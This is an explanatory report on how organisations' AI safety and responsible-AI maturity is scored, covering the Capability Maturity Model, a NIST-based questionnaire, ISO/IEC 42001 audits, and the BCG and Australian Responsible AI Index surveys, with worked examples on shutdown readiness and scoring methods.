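# Measuring the maturity of AI safety practices in organisations

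## What a maturity score measures and how one is built

An AI maturity assessment rates how fully an organisation has put its practices for managing AI into effect, usually on a scale of four or five levels. An organisation at the lowest level normally has no plan, while one at the highest runs controls on every relevant system and keeps checking and improving them. Technology companies, consultancies and academics have built such scales, and one survey applied its scale to a thousand companies. Most of these surveys measure "responsible AI", which covers practices that make AI safe, fair, private, secure and accountable, so safety is only part of what they score.

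Take a company with a written AI policy and a committee of senior managers that meets every quarter to apply it. One afternoon its customer-service system starts giving out other customers' details, and the head of security asks how quickly the engineers can switch it off. Nobody can say. The case is invented but not far-fetched: when ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance, polled 681 such people in Europe, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. (Some of them may have had a colleague who did.)

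An assessor who looks at that company's policy and committee would call it fairly mature, while one who looks at its ability to stop a system that is doing damage would call it hardly mature at all. Both would have their facts right, so a single score has to favour one assessment or blend the two.

### From software contractors to AI

The best-known maturity model began as a way for the US government to judge the companies that wrote its software. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) dates the work to November 1986, when the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University took up the government's request. Philip Crosby's book *Quality Is Free* (1979) had already described five stages through which firms adopt quality practices, and a group at IBM under Watts Humphrey adapted them to software before Humphrey moved to the institute.

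The model has five levels. At the "initial" level, people improvise, and success depends on who is on the project. "Repeatable" organisations control cost and schedule well enough to repeat an earlier success. "Defined" organisations have a documented process that each project adapts to its own needs. At the "managed" level, the organisation measures its process and its products, and at the "optimizing" level it uses those measurements to change the process and prevent defects.

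The levels put improvements in order. Peer review of code sits at the third level, for example, because a team without basic project management will drop its reviews when a deadline approaches. Paulk and colleagues therefore advised against skipping levels, although they allowed that an organisation can benefit from a higher-level practice early on. They also called the levels an ordinal scale, which means that the numbers give a ranking, but the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily equal to the step from 4 to 5. Averaging companies' levels to get a score such as 2.3 assumes that the steps are equal, and several AI surveys make this assumption.

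Even in software, the upper end of the scale had little evidence behind it. So few organisations were at levels 4 and 5 in 1993 that the institute defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

Maturity models for AI use the same format without the experience it was based on. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) reviewed maturity models for AI ethics and found that private companies, especially large technology firms and consultancies, had written most of them. They objected to the fixed order of the stages. Microsoft's model puts support from senior management last, which may be the order in a large corporation, but in a small firm the founder usually starts the effort. Salesforce's model starts with policy and moves on to implementation, and one start-up worried that it would score badly because it had working processes but had not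 yet written them up as policy. The paper's own model follows the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and leaves the order open.

Newer maturity models cover AI agents, which plan and act through other software. According to *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents in companies, these models measure whether governance activities exist and how broadly a company has adopted them. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) instead grades one released version of an agent, regardless of what the company behind it is like.

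### Commitments, processes, safeguards and outcomes

"Maturity" can refer to four different things, as the shutdown problem shows. The first is a commitment, such as a company's public promise to keep its AI under human control. The second is an organisational process, such as a named manager with the authority to order a shutdown and a procedure for reaching that manager at night. The third is a working safeguard, such as a switch that engineers have tried on the live system, with a record of how long the shutdown took. The fourth is the outcome, meaning how much harm people suffered when a system went wrong.

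A company can have any of these without the next. Dotan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of public disclosures for 2022, in which 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or "thought leadership". Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. More than 2% probably keep such a log, since companies have little reason to advertise one, but under-reporting would have to be enormous to close a gap that large.

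*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,000 companies by Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, turned part of this distinction into two scores. Organisational maturity measures how developed a company's policies, roles, committees and processes for AI are, and operational maturity measures how fully concrete safeguards are working on the AI systems themselves. 9% of companies reached the top organisational level and 0.8% reached the top operational level, though the two scores follow different rules, which may explain some of the gap.

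The line between organisational and operational maturity is not always clear. Reuel and colleagues count monitoring released systems and planning for security incidents as organisational, but count attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in a model as operational. Monitoring could arguably be operational too. An organisation can therefore have a high organisational score even if its safeguards have not been switched on.

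Paulk and colleagues distinguished a software team's capability, the range of results one can expect from its process, from its performance, the results it actually gets. Most AI maturity instruments measure capability, or something even further removed from outcomes. Dotan and colleagues deliberately left outcomes out of theirs, arguing that fairness and similar concepts depend too much on context for one outcome measure to fit every company. They conceded that a company could therefore look mature while its systems did harm.

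Counting harms directly also has problems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. Editors check each submission, but coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The count also isn't adjusted for how much AI is used, so wider use would push it up even if every company had become more careful.

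### Responsible AI and AI safety

In the framework that Stanford HAI uses, safety is one of fourteen dimensions of responsible AI and is grouped with security and robustness in a layer on controlling risk. The other dimensions include privacy, explainability, fairness and environmental sustainability. A company can therefore raise its total score without making its systems any less likely to malfunction, for example by measuring the carbon footprint of its data centres.

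Improving one dimension can also worsen another. Stanford HAI reports studies of AI models in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy. If the same is true of the systems a company runs, its total score could stay steady while one property improves and another gets worse.

An AI safety practice is a measure that an organisation takes to prevent, detect or limit harm from its AI systems. Testing, monitoring, incident response and the ability to shut a system down are the plainest examples. Discrimination is a harm too, so the line between safety and fairness is partly a convention, but it is a useful one because surveys usually ask about the two separately. The questionnaire that Reuel and colleagues used shows how the sorting works:

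| Topic in the questionnaire | Examples of what companies were asked about | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Deliberate attempts to find harmful behaviour (red teaming); defences against attack; handling of low-confidence outputs | Direct |
| Human interaction | Filters against misuse; monitoring for unusual use; testing for misuse | Mostly direct |
| Monitoring and cybersecurity | Watching released systems for risks; a response plan for AI security incidents | Direct |
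| Accountability | Logs of outputs; incident tracking; outside audits; redress for those affected | Mixed |
| Fairness | Representative data; performance across demographic groups | Separate topic |
| Environment | Energy use and carbon footprint | None |

The questionnaire has no item on whether the company can shut a system down, or how fast. The closest items cover the incident response plan and "failover" plans, but a failover plan is meant to keep a system available. So even the safety part of a responsible AI score can fail to reflect the weakness in the opening case.

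### From practices to a score

The first step in building a maturity score is choosing which practices to assess, and any practices left out cannot affect the result. The Capability Maturity Model has 18 process areas, the NIST-based model has 60 statements, and *AgentStripes* has 40 capabilities.

The next step is to describe each level. For cybersecurity, Reuel and colleagues' levels run from no awareness of AI-related risks, through ad hoc use of existing policies, to an AI-specific response plan combined with model audits and adversarial testing. Because descriptions like these combine several things, a company that tests its models thoroughly but has no response plan doesn't clearly fit any level, and two such companies may well choose different ones.

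Then somebody collects answers or evidence and turns them into points. With five levels, the usual points are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The alternative is all-or-nothing scoring, which gives full points for a practice that is completely in place and zero for anything less. This choice can affect the score more than the practices do. For example, a company halfway through introducing every safeguard gets 50 under graded points and 0 under all-or-nothing. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues), a set of 28 tests from Google for machine-learning systems, gives half a point for a test that people run by hand and a whole point for an automated one.

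Averaging the points requires a weight for each practice. If practice *i* has score *s* and weight *w*, the total is the sum of the products *w* × *s* divided by the sum of the weights. Many instruments weight every question equally, so a topic with six questions counts three times as much as a topic with two, regardless of which is more dangerous to neglect.

Last, the builder divides the range of total scores into levels. Reuel and colleagues set the boundaries at 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 points out of 100. Companies with 38 and 62 points therefore share a level, but a company with 63 is on the next one.

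### Averages and weakest links

Averaging is only one way to combine scores. The other main one lets the weakest practice decide. Here are two invented companies and five practices, each with points from 0 to 100:

| Practice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Written AI policy | 100 | 50 |
| Oversight committee | 100 | 50 |
| Testing before release | 75 | 50 |
| Monitoring after release | 75 | 50 |
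| Tested shutdown procedure | 0 | 50 |
| **Average** | **70** | **50** |
| **Weakest practice** | **0** | **50** |

With the boundaries just given, averaging puts Company A on level 4 and Company B on level 3. If the weakest practice determines the level, A drops to level 1 and B stays on level 3.

Giving the shutdown procedure more weight can narrow the difference, but the weight has to be large to close it. If the procedure counts three times as much as each other practice, A's average becomes 350 ÷ 7 = 50, and the companies tie. B scores higher only when the weight is above three.

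The Capability Maturity Model is a weakest-link method. An organisation reaches a level only if it satisfies every process area in that level, which means meeting all of each area's goals. A contractor that handled five of the six areas at level 2 perfectly and failed at the sixth remained at level 1. Breck and colleagues combine the methods. They add up points within each of four sections and take the lowest section score as the final score, so that a team cannot neglect any section. In the example, if the policy and the committee form one section and the three safeguards form another, and each section is scored by averaging its items, both companies score 50.

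The right rule depends on whether strength in one practice can make up for weakness in another. Thorough testing before release can make up for some weakness in monitoring afterwards, but a committee cannot make up for a missing off switch, and monitoring is of limited use to people who cannot stop the damage they see. For safety, this favours some kind of minimum. However, a minimum discards most of the information (a company with four perfect practices and one zero scores the same as a company with five zeros), and a single mistaken answer can drastically lower the score.

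*AgentStripes* combines a weighted average with minimum requirements for each level. When Naik and colleagues tried it on 30 public code repositories for agents, the minimum requirements, not the weights, determined the levels. The rules require evidence from actual runs for more than two of the seven "stripes", and the team had only code and documentation, so no agent could get higher, whatever its score.

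### Who supplies the evidence

Self-report, in which someone in the organisation answers a questionnaire, is the cheapest source of evidence. It is the only practical way to reach a thousand companies, and it can cover practices that leave no public trace. But the answers depend on what the respondent knows and would like to be true. Reuel and colleagues list social desirability, the wish to give an answer that looks good, among the biases in their survey.

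Outsiders can instead score a company on what it publishes. This relies less on the company's opinion of itself, but outsiders can't tell an unpublished safeguard from a missing one. Disclosure can also change independently of safety practices. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so outsiders had less public information to assess.

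Reviewers with internal access can check the claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, with four levels of assurance based on how much the auditors get to see. At the lowest level, auditors have a few weeks and get access to several versions of a model and limited non-public information. The next level takes months and adds internal safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, information on past incidents and interviews with staff.

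The software model relied on this kind of access from the start. Staff at a site filled in a questionnaire, and a trained team tallied the answers to decide what to investigate, then visited to interview people and read documents. Paulk and colleagues complained that too many users had mistaken the questionnaire for the model itself. A survey of AI maturity across a thousand companies is in effect only the questionnaire step, with no interviews or document review.

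Assessors with access to an organisation can still reach different results. The software institute ran its visits in two forms, an open and collaborative one for organisations that wanted to improve and an audit for government buyers choosing a contractor. Paulk and colleagues warned that results could differ even between repeat visits of the same form, for instance because the team looked at other projects. Naik and colleagues measured something similar with language models as the judges. They found that 27 of 30 agents kept their level when the judges saw the same evidence a second time, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed.

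## Assessing one organisation against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Dotan and colleagues wrote their maturity model for people who assess one organisation at a time, whether insiders planning improvements or outsiders such as investors. It follows NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means acting on the results, including by withdrawing a system. NIST breaks each function into numbered subcategories but sets no levels of maturity, so Dotan and colleagues added a scoring method.

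### The questionnaire

The questionnaire turns the subcategories into statements about actions that an assessor can check. One statement is that the organisation regularly evaluates and documents security problems in the system. Dotan and colleagues avoided general claims such as "Our AI systems are fair".

Which statements apply depends on the system's stage of development. Fourteen apply from the planning stage, another 35 once the organisation is collecting data and building the model, and the last ten after release. (These add up to 59, although the paper gives the total as 60.) A team that is still designing its product therefore doesn't score lower for not monitoring it.

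The Stanford and Accenture questionnaire had no item on shutting a system down. Two statements cover it here, though neither specifies how quickly it should happen. One is about keeping a mechanism for deactivating the system, and the other is about watching for problems that should trigger deactivation and taking the system offline when they occur.

Assessors can also choose how much detail to go into. The statements are grouped into nine topics, and to save time an assessor can score only the topics, for the organisation as a whole. Assessors can also score every statement for every system, which means 590 judgements for a company with ten released systems. Both methods produce scores from 1 to 5, so anyone comparing two companies needs to know which method each assessor used.

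### Scoring one statement

The assessor rates each statement low, medium or high on three criteria:

- **Coverage** is how much of the recommended activity the organisation carries out.
- **Robustness** is how dependably it does so. Dotan and colleagues look for regular work under a company-wide policy, trained staff, enough resources, adaptation to changes and failures, and the involvement of senior management and all the core departments.
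- **Input diversity** is the range of people, inside and outside the organisation, whose views shape the activity.

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give a 2; 6 or 7 give a 3; 8 give a 4; and 9 give a 5.

Here is how the company with the leaking customer-service system might do on the statement about taking a system offline, with two invented sets of evidence:

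| Criterion | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A policy promises to withdraw unsafe systems, but nobody watches for the problems that should trigger this. Low (1) | Staff watch for a written list of triggers and can take the system offline. High (3) |
| Robustness | One engineer remembers switching the system off last year. Low (1) | Trained staff are on call day and night. They hold a drill every quarter, log how long it took, fix what went wrong and report to senior managers and every core department. High (3) |
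| Input diversity | The engineers decide by themselves. Low (1) | Security, legal and customer support helped to choose the triggers, but customers had no say. Medium (2) |
| **Total** | **3 points, score 1** | **8 points, score 4** |

If the engineers in the strong case had chosen the triggers alone, the total would drop to 7 points and the score to 3, the same score as a company rated medium on everything. Dotan and colleagues included input diversity because understanding a system's effects takes many perspectives. That is a good reason to consult widely about which harms to look for, but it's less clear why a shutdown drill that works every time should lose a point or two because of who was consulted.

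The assessor also has to write down the evidence and reasoning behind each score. Company documents and first-hand knowledge of how people do the work both count as evidence. Dotan and colleagues want assessors to distinguish between finding no evidence of a practice and finding evidence that the company doesn't do it. But that distinction appears only in the comments, because both findings can lead to the same low score.

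Dotan and colleagues' own worked examples have this problem. They scored two companies on the topic of measuring risk, using one published document for each. OpenAI's 1,200-word statement on safety from April 2023 rated low on all three criteria and got a 1. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test got a 3, with high coverage, medium robustness and low input diversity. OpenAI published a much more detailed, 27-page framework in December 2023, though it covered only catastrophic risks. The 1 is a grade for a short web page, and Dotan and colleagues do qualify it with the words "based on this document". The examples also switch to a four-point scale of agreement, on which a 3 means "somewhat agree" rather than marking the midpoint.

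### Combining the scores

Dotan and colleagues offer two ways to combine the scores. An assessor can average them by function, which helps to show what kind of work is missing. A company that is strong on "govern" and weak on the rest may be writing policies that it doesn't carry out. One that is strong on "govern" and "manage" but weak on "map" and "measure" may be acting on risks it hasn't understood. An assessor who has scored the individual statements can instead average by subject, such as privacy or security. This can expose a company that advertises its work on privacy while ignoring fairness.

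Averaging scores by function can still hide that a company has no way to take a system offline. The paper labels 24 statements as "manage", and only two of them are about taking a system offline. A company that scored 1 on those two and 5 on the other 22 would average 4.67.

### What silence in public documents can show

Dotan and colleagues started from a gap between promises and practice, with 76% of large companies making promises and 2% keeping an incident log. Both figures come from a 2024 report on public disclosures, *Evaluating AI Governance*, which two of them wrote with four other people. The maturity paper does not state how many companies the report covered or which documents were searched.

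The gap is partly due to the 76% including any company that made a commitment, employed ethics staff or spoke publicly about AI ethics, while the 2% includes only companies with one specific record.

Later counts have found the same pattern. According to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, which summarises a UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report on 2,972 companies, 43.7% of the companies publicly communicate an AI strategy and 2.7% have a model registry. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that 38% of 200 technology companies had public AI principles and just over 10% explained their internal governance. These counts support the view that companies publish less about concrete practices than about principles. They are weak evidence that the practices are missing, because they too rely largely on what companies choose to disclose.

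The results also depend on which sources researchers use. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 8% of 3,048 US companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI. The UNESCO figure is 40%, but it covers a different set of companies and also counts oversight by a committee. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the UNESCO data also include survey answers, which can reveal practices that companies never published. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) used the formal reports of 50 large companies and excluded websites, so it wouldn't have counted the OpenAI statement that scored a 1.

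Reporting rules also affect what companies disclose. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of UK annual reports, found that companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, often mentioned AI without attributing any risk to it. The study suggests that AIM's lighter governance rules are part of the reason. It also concludes that disclosure data alone cannot show whether gaps between sectors come from weaker governance, different views of the risk or reporting habits.

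*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measures how much companies leave out of their risk disclosures. It compares 1,901 incidents from public databases with the filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator, which requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, even though all of them were already public.

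The 2% figure for companies with an incident log is best read as a minimum, assuming that the companies that reported a log really had one. If companies seldom tell investors about incidents that are already in public databases, they have even less reason to mention an internal incident log.

A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when the practice is something companies want people to see. The 24% that reported no commitment, no ethics staff and no thought leadership probably had little of any of them, since a public commitment means little if nobody can find it. Even if a company has safeguards in private, an outsider who finds no record of them has no basis for relying on them.

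### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor with access to the company can ask for its unpublished records, as happens in certification to ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records an organisation uses to manage its AI.

LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification firm's guide for its clients, describes two visits. The first usually takes two days. The auditor reads the AI policy, the risk assessment and the "statement of applicability", which sets out the controls the organisation has selected, and checks that these controls fit the risks. On the second visit, the audit team checks whether staff follow the documents by interviewing people, examining records and testing a sample of controls. The team also confirms that the organisation has carried out an internal audit and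 a management review. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says this second stage takes three to nine days or more.

The records include some that companies rarely publish. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard lists impact assessments, staff competence records, and monitoring and event logs among the typical documents. LRQA's auditors also review incident reporting on their later visits, normally every six months. The certificate lasts three years.

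The auditor classifies problems as major or minor instead of giving points. If part of the management system is missing or has failed, LRQA records a "major nonconformity" and delays the certificate until a follow-up audit. A weakness that hasn't yet done significant damage is a "minor nonconformity", and the company can still get its certificate if it proposes a correction.

Conformity is a threshold and doesn't correspond to any particular maturity level. A company that barely meets the requirements gets the same certificate as one that goes far beyond them, and a company with one major failure gets none, however good the rest of its work is. The certificate also applies to an agreed scope, which may not be the whole company. NIST has published a table matching its subcategories to clauses in the final draft of the standard, so an assessor could reuse much of the audit evidence. But a match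 only means that two requirements cover the same subject, so the assessor would still have to decide whether to give a 3 or a 5.

An audit might have caught the missing off switch. If the company had listed a shutdown procedure among its controls, the auditor could have asked for the test records, and a procedure that nobody knew how to carry out should count as a nonconformity. Otherwise, the auditor would have had to notice that the company's risks called for such a procedure. LRQA warns clients that auditors work from samples and can miss problems.

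### Agreement between assessors

Both methods depend on the assessor's judgement. For certification, the main response has been to regulate the auditors. In July 2025, ISO published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, so that they have the right expertise and work consistently (ISO, 2025). These requirements are sensible, but they don't show how often two audit teams would reach the same decision.

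Dotan and colleagues called the subjectivity of their scores "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted assessors to explain their judgements. They tested the model in consultations and dry runs with a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including NIST staff who had worked on the framework. They then used the feedback to make the model clearer and easier to use. They still expected "vast variations in evaluator behaviors" and were recording how groups of people used the model. The paper reports no results from those sessions and no measure of agreement between assessors, and they don't seem to have published either since.

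Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two assessors that corrects for matches expected by chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). Suppose two assessors give the same score to 60% of statements, and chance alone would produce 25%. Kappa is then 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For scores from 1 to 5, a weighted version is better, because the basic one treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as serious as one between 1 and 5.

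Allmendinger and colleagues published agreement figures for a related task, in which two language models sorted incidents into categories. Over three runs, the models' kappa was between 0.88 and 0.90 for the type of risk, and between 0.66 and 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. Identifying the deployer is a more factual task than deciding whether a company's drills deserve "medium" or "high" for robustness, so assessors using the NIST-based model may well agree less.

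Small disagreements can also change the result. If two assessors differ by one grade on one criterion, their totals differ by one point, and four of the six possible one-point steps between 3 and 9 change the final score. A useful trial would test whether assessors agree when they have the same file of evidence, and whether they still agree when each gathers their own. Naik and colleagues' language-model judges were much less consistent when the evidence changed.

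### A framework under revision

NIST is also revising the framework behind the model, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The maturity model follows the 2023 text, so the revision won't affect its scores unless somebody updates the model. If that happens, the statements on environmental impact seem the most likely to be cut or changed. Input diversity may be dropped too, since Dotan and colleagues based it on the framework's emphasis on hearing from a wide range of people. It supplies up to a third of the points for every statement, so dropping it would change a company's scores even if the company had changed nothing.

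## Claimed and measured practice in the BCG survey and the Australian index

Researchers who survey a thousand companies can't check each manager's summary against company records, as an assessor with access to them could. Instead, they ask the manager how far the company has progressed overall, which gives its claimed maturity. They also ask about individual practices and use the answers to calculate its measured maturity. If the claimed level is higher, they conclude that the company overestimates its maturity.

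Both levels still rely on one manager's answers. A gap between them shows that those answers are inconsistent, but doesn't prove that the lower level is right. The manager can be wrong in both the general and the detailed answers, but the detailed ones are probably closer to the truth, because it is harder to be vague about whether a committee exists than about whether a company is "responsible".

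### BCG's survey of large organisations

In 2021 the consultancy BCG used this design with executives at 1,034 organisations in nine industries. Each organisation had at least 2,000 employees, at least $500 million in revenue and some AI work under way. The respondents were managers or above and worked directly on developing, using or managing AI.

When asked to pick one of four descriptions of their responsible AI programme, 2% of the executives reported no progress, 11% said they had defined principles, 52% said they had partially implemented a programme and 35% said they had fully implemented one. They also answered 21 questions covering seven dimensions. One dimension combined safety with security and robustness, and another, "human plus AI", included whether people keep authority over the systems. The other five were fairness, transparency, accountability, data and privacy, and social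 and environmental effects.

BCG then used cluster analysis, which groups organisations with similar answers, to sort them into four stages: lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%). After comparing each executive's claim with the organisation's stage, BCG concluded that about 55% of organisations were less advanced than they believed. Among those claiming full implementation, the share was 54%. BCG put the 55% figure at the top of its press release, *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity*.

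BCG doesn't say which claims it matched with which stages. The obvious rule is to pair them in order, so that "partially implemented" is accurate only for an organisation that is at least "advanced". The published percentages are compatible with this rule. Organisations that wrongly claimed full implementation make up 19% of the sample (54% of 35%). The other organisations that overestimated their maturity, 36% of the sample, claimed partial implementation or defined principles. They make up 57% of the organisations that made those two claims, so overestimation was about as common in the middle of the scale as at the top.

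The rule is also hardest to defend in the middle. An organisation in the developing stage has probably put part of its programme into effect, so an executive who calls the programme "partially implemented" may be right. If that answer counts as accurate for developing organisations too, the only overestimators left are the 19% at the top and some of the 14% in the lagging stage, so the total can't be more than about 33%.

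The 54% figure is more convincing. "Fully implemented" is a strong claim, and BCG describes leading organisations as having reached maturity in all seven dimensions, so an organisation outside that group had, by its own executive's account, left something unfinished. However, cluster analysis sets the boundaries between stages according to the organisations in the sample, so the same answers could place an organisation in a different stage in another survey.

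### Four editions of the Australian index

The Australian Responsible AI Index has made similar comparisons several times. Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute launched it in 2021 with the research firm Fifth Quadrant, according to IAG, an insurer that co-sponsored the first edition. Later editions came out in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The respondents are people who shape AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees. The 2022 edition also included organisations that only planned to adopt AI within a year, while the later ones covered only those using or introducing it.

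The early scores were based mostly on organisations' claims about themselves. In Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022* (2022), three-quarters of the score came from executives rating their organisations from 0 to 10 on 16 statements, such as having leaders who are committed to responsible AI. The other quarter was a count of 13 actions, meant to correct for executives who rated their organisations too highly. The correction was weak, because an organisation that gave itself 8 for every statement and had taken none of the actions would still have scored 60 out of 100, just under the mean of 62.

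All 13 actions became less common between 2021 and 2022, and the average share of organisations taking each one fell from 29% to 23%. The mean score still rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.1, because the self-ratings went up.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) replaced the self-ratings in the score with a list of 38 practices. An organisation gets two points for a practice it has implemented, one for a practice it plans to implement within 12 months and none otherwise. The practices fall under five dimensions: accountability and oversight, safety and resilience, fairness, transparency, and explainability and contestability (whether people can understand and challenge a decision). Each dimension makes up 20% of the overall score, which is out of 100. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) kept this method but expanded the list to 45 practices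 to match the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

| Edition | Respondents | Basis of the score | Mean | Segments, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | Self-ratings and actions | 62 | Planning 20%, Initiating 34%, Developing 38%, Maturing 8% |
| 2022 | 439 | Self-ratings and actions | 62 | Planning 14%, Initiating 46%, Developing 37%, Maturing 3% |
| 2024 | 413 | 38 practices, done or planned | 44 | Emerging 16%, Developing 48%, Implementing 28%, Leading 8% |
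| 2025 | 418 | 45 practices, done or planned | 43 | Emerging 17%, Developing 48%, Implementing 23%, Leading 12% |

The drop from 62 to 44 is therefore due to a change of method, and Fifth Quadrant warns against comparing most of the 2024 results with earlier ones. The segment names can also mislead, since "Developing" meant a score of 65 to 79 in 2022 but has meant 25 to 49 since 2024. The last two editions are easier to compare, but the rise in the Leading segment from 8% to 12% is small enough to be due to chance.

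Because the index gives points for plans, an organisation that has adopted none of the 38 practices but plans to adopt them all scores 50. That puts it in the Implementing segment, alongside organisations that Fifth Quadrant credits with "solid frameworks". There may be no such organisation, but plans do raise the average. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices on average. Those practices account for about three-quarters of the mean score of 44, and plans account for the rest.

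The index also weights its dimensions equally, so a practice adds more to the score when its dimension has fewer practices. In 2025, the accountability and oversight dimension had 13 practices, and the explainability and contestability dimension had six. Setting up recourse for people harmed by an AI system therefore added 3.3 points, while setting up oversight suited to autonomous systems added 1.5.

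In the 2025 index, organisations averaged 8 out of 20 for safety and resilience. Only accountability and oversight scored lower, at 7. Two-thirds of organisations used AI systems from outside vendors, yet only 21% had assessed vendors' claims about performance. The index's list of 45 practices includes neither a shutdown procedure nor an incident response plan. The closest item is a mechanism for people to intervene in critical AI decisions, which 37% said they had.

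### Agreement with principles

The Australian reports also compare what executives believe about their AI with what their organisations have done. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022 Executive Summary* (2022), an average of 82% agreed with statements about how well their AI followed the government's ethics principles, while an average of 24% had taken a related action. The equivalent figures in 2024 were 78% and 29%.

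To get these averages, Fifth Quadrant paired one statement with one practice for each of eight principles. In 2024, for example, 82% agreed that their AI systems "are designed to be safe and to not harm or deceive people", but 37% had carried out safety risk assessments. This difference is worrying because it is hard to see what many of those who agreed without carrying out an assessment based their confidence on.

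Other pairs are much weaker. For privacy and security, Fifth Quadrant compared the 84% who said their systems complied with the relevant regulations to the 31% who had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems, but an organisation can obey the law and have no vulnerabilities to report. The pairs also changed between editions. In 2022, the practice for transparency was producing materials to explain how the AI makes decisions. In 2024, it was publicly reporting the system's limitations, which 29% had done, although 39% had produced explanatory materials. The fall in the overall gap from 58 points to 49 is therefore weak evidence that Australian organisations became more realistic.

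In the 2024 Australian survey, an average of 29% of all organisations had adopted a given practice. Nobody checked whether organisations that believed they used AI safely and responsibly were correct. Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, nevertheless said in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78% of businesses held this belief and that it was correct in only 29% of cases.

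In 2025 the comparison changed again, to the share of executives who rated their performance at 8 or more out of 10 against the share who had adopted a related practice. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports the largest gap, 35 points, for human oversight. It found that 58% were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control, while 23% had oversight measures designed for self-learning or autonomous systems. But the survey also covered mechanisms for human intervention, which are much closer to what the executives had rated. Since 37% had these mechanisms, the gap on this measure is 21 points.

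A better test is to look at the organisations that had done the least. Among the 70 in the Emerging segment in 2025, 73% agreed that their AI systems were designed to be safe, yet none of the 45 practices was in place at more than 19% of them. Low adoption is partly a result of how the segment is defined, since it consists of organisations with few practices in place or planned, but it is surprising that so many still agreed. Some may have unusually simple systems that need few safeguards. Others may tend to agree with statements whatever the content.

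### The online self-assessment

Alongside the 2025 index, Fifth Quadrant released an online version that any organisation could complete to get a tailored report. Nearly 250 did, with a mean score of 44. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* compares this with the main survey's mean of 43 and concludes that 44 is "a fair reading of the national picture".

The online group and the main survey have matching means but different distributions. Fifth Quadrant found 31% of the online group in the Emerging segment, compared with 17% in the main survey, and 21% in the Leading segment, compared with 12%. These gaps of 14 and 9 points are too large to dismiss as chance, which would typically shift such differences by about three points in samples of this size.

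| | Main survey, 2025 | Online self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 43 | 44 |
| Emerging (0–24) | 17% | 31% |
| Two middle segments (25–69) | 71% | 48% |
| Leading (70–100) | 12% | 21% |

The online group had more weak organisations and more strong ones, and these differences cancelled out in the mean. More than half of this group was at one extreme or the other, so the mean is a poor guide to a typical organisation in it.

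How people found the tool may explain the split. A government page for businesses, *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, promoted it while encouraging smaller organisations to take small steps. Fifth Quadrant's *AI Leadership Summit 2025* (2025) describes staff urging people at a sold-out AI conference to try it. The page could have attracted beginners looking for help, while the conference could have brought in people who already ran AI programmes. This is a guess, but the respondents certainly selected themselves, because the results include only people who heard about the tool and wanted a score.

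The main survey isn't a random sample of the country either, because it drew its respondents from a commercial online panel of business people. A quarter of the organisations had at least 1,000 employees, a far higher proportion than among Australian businesses overall. Fifth Quadrant adjusts for this kind of imbalance in another survey. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026) describes the firm's monthly poll of at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses, which is weighted by industry, state and number of employees.

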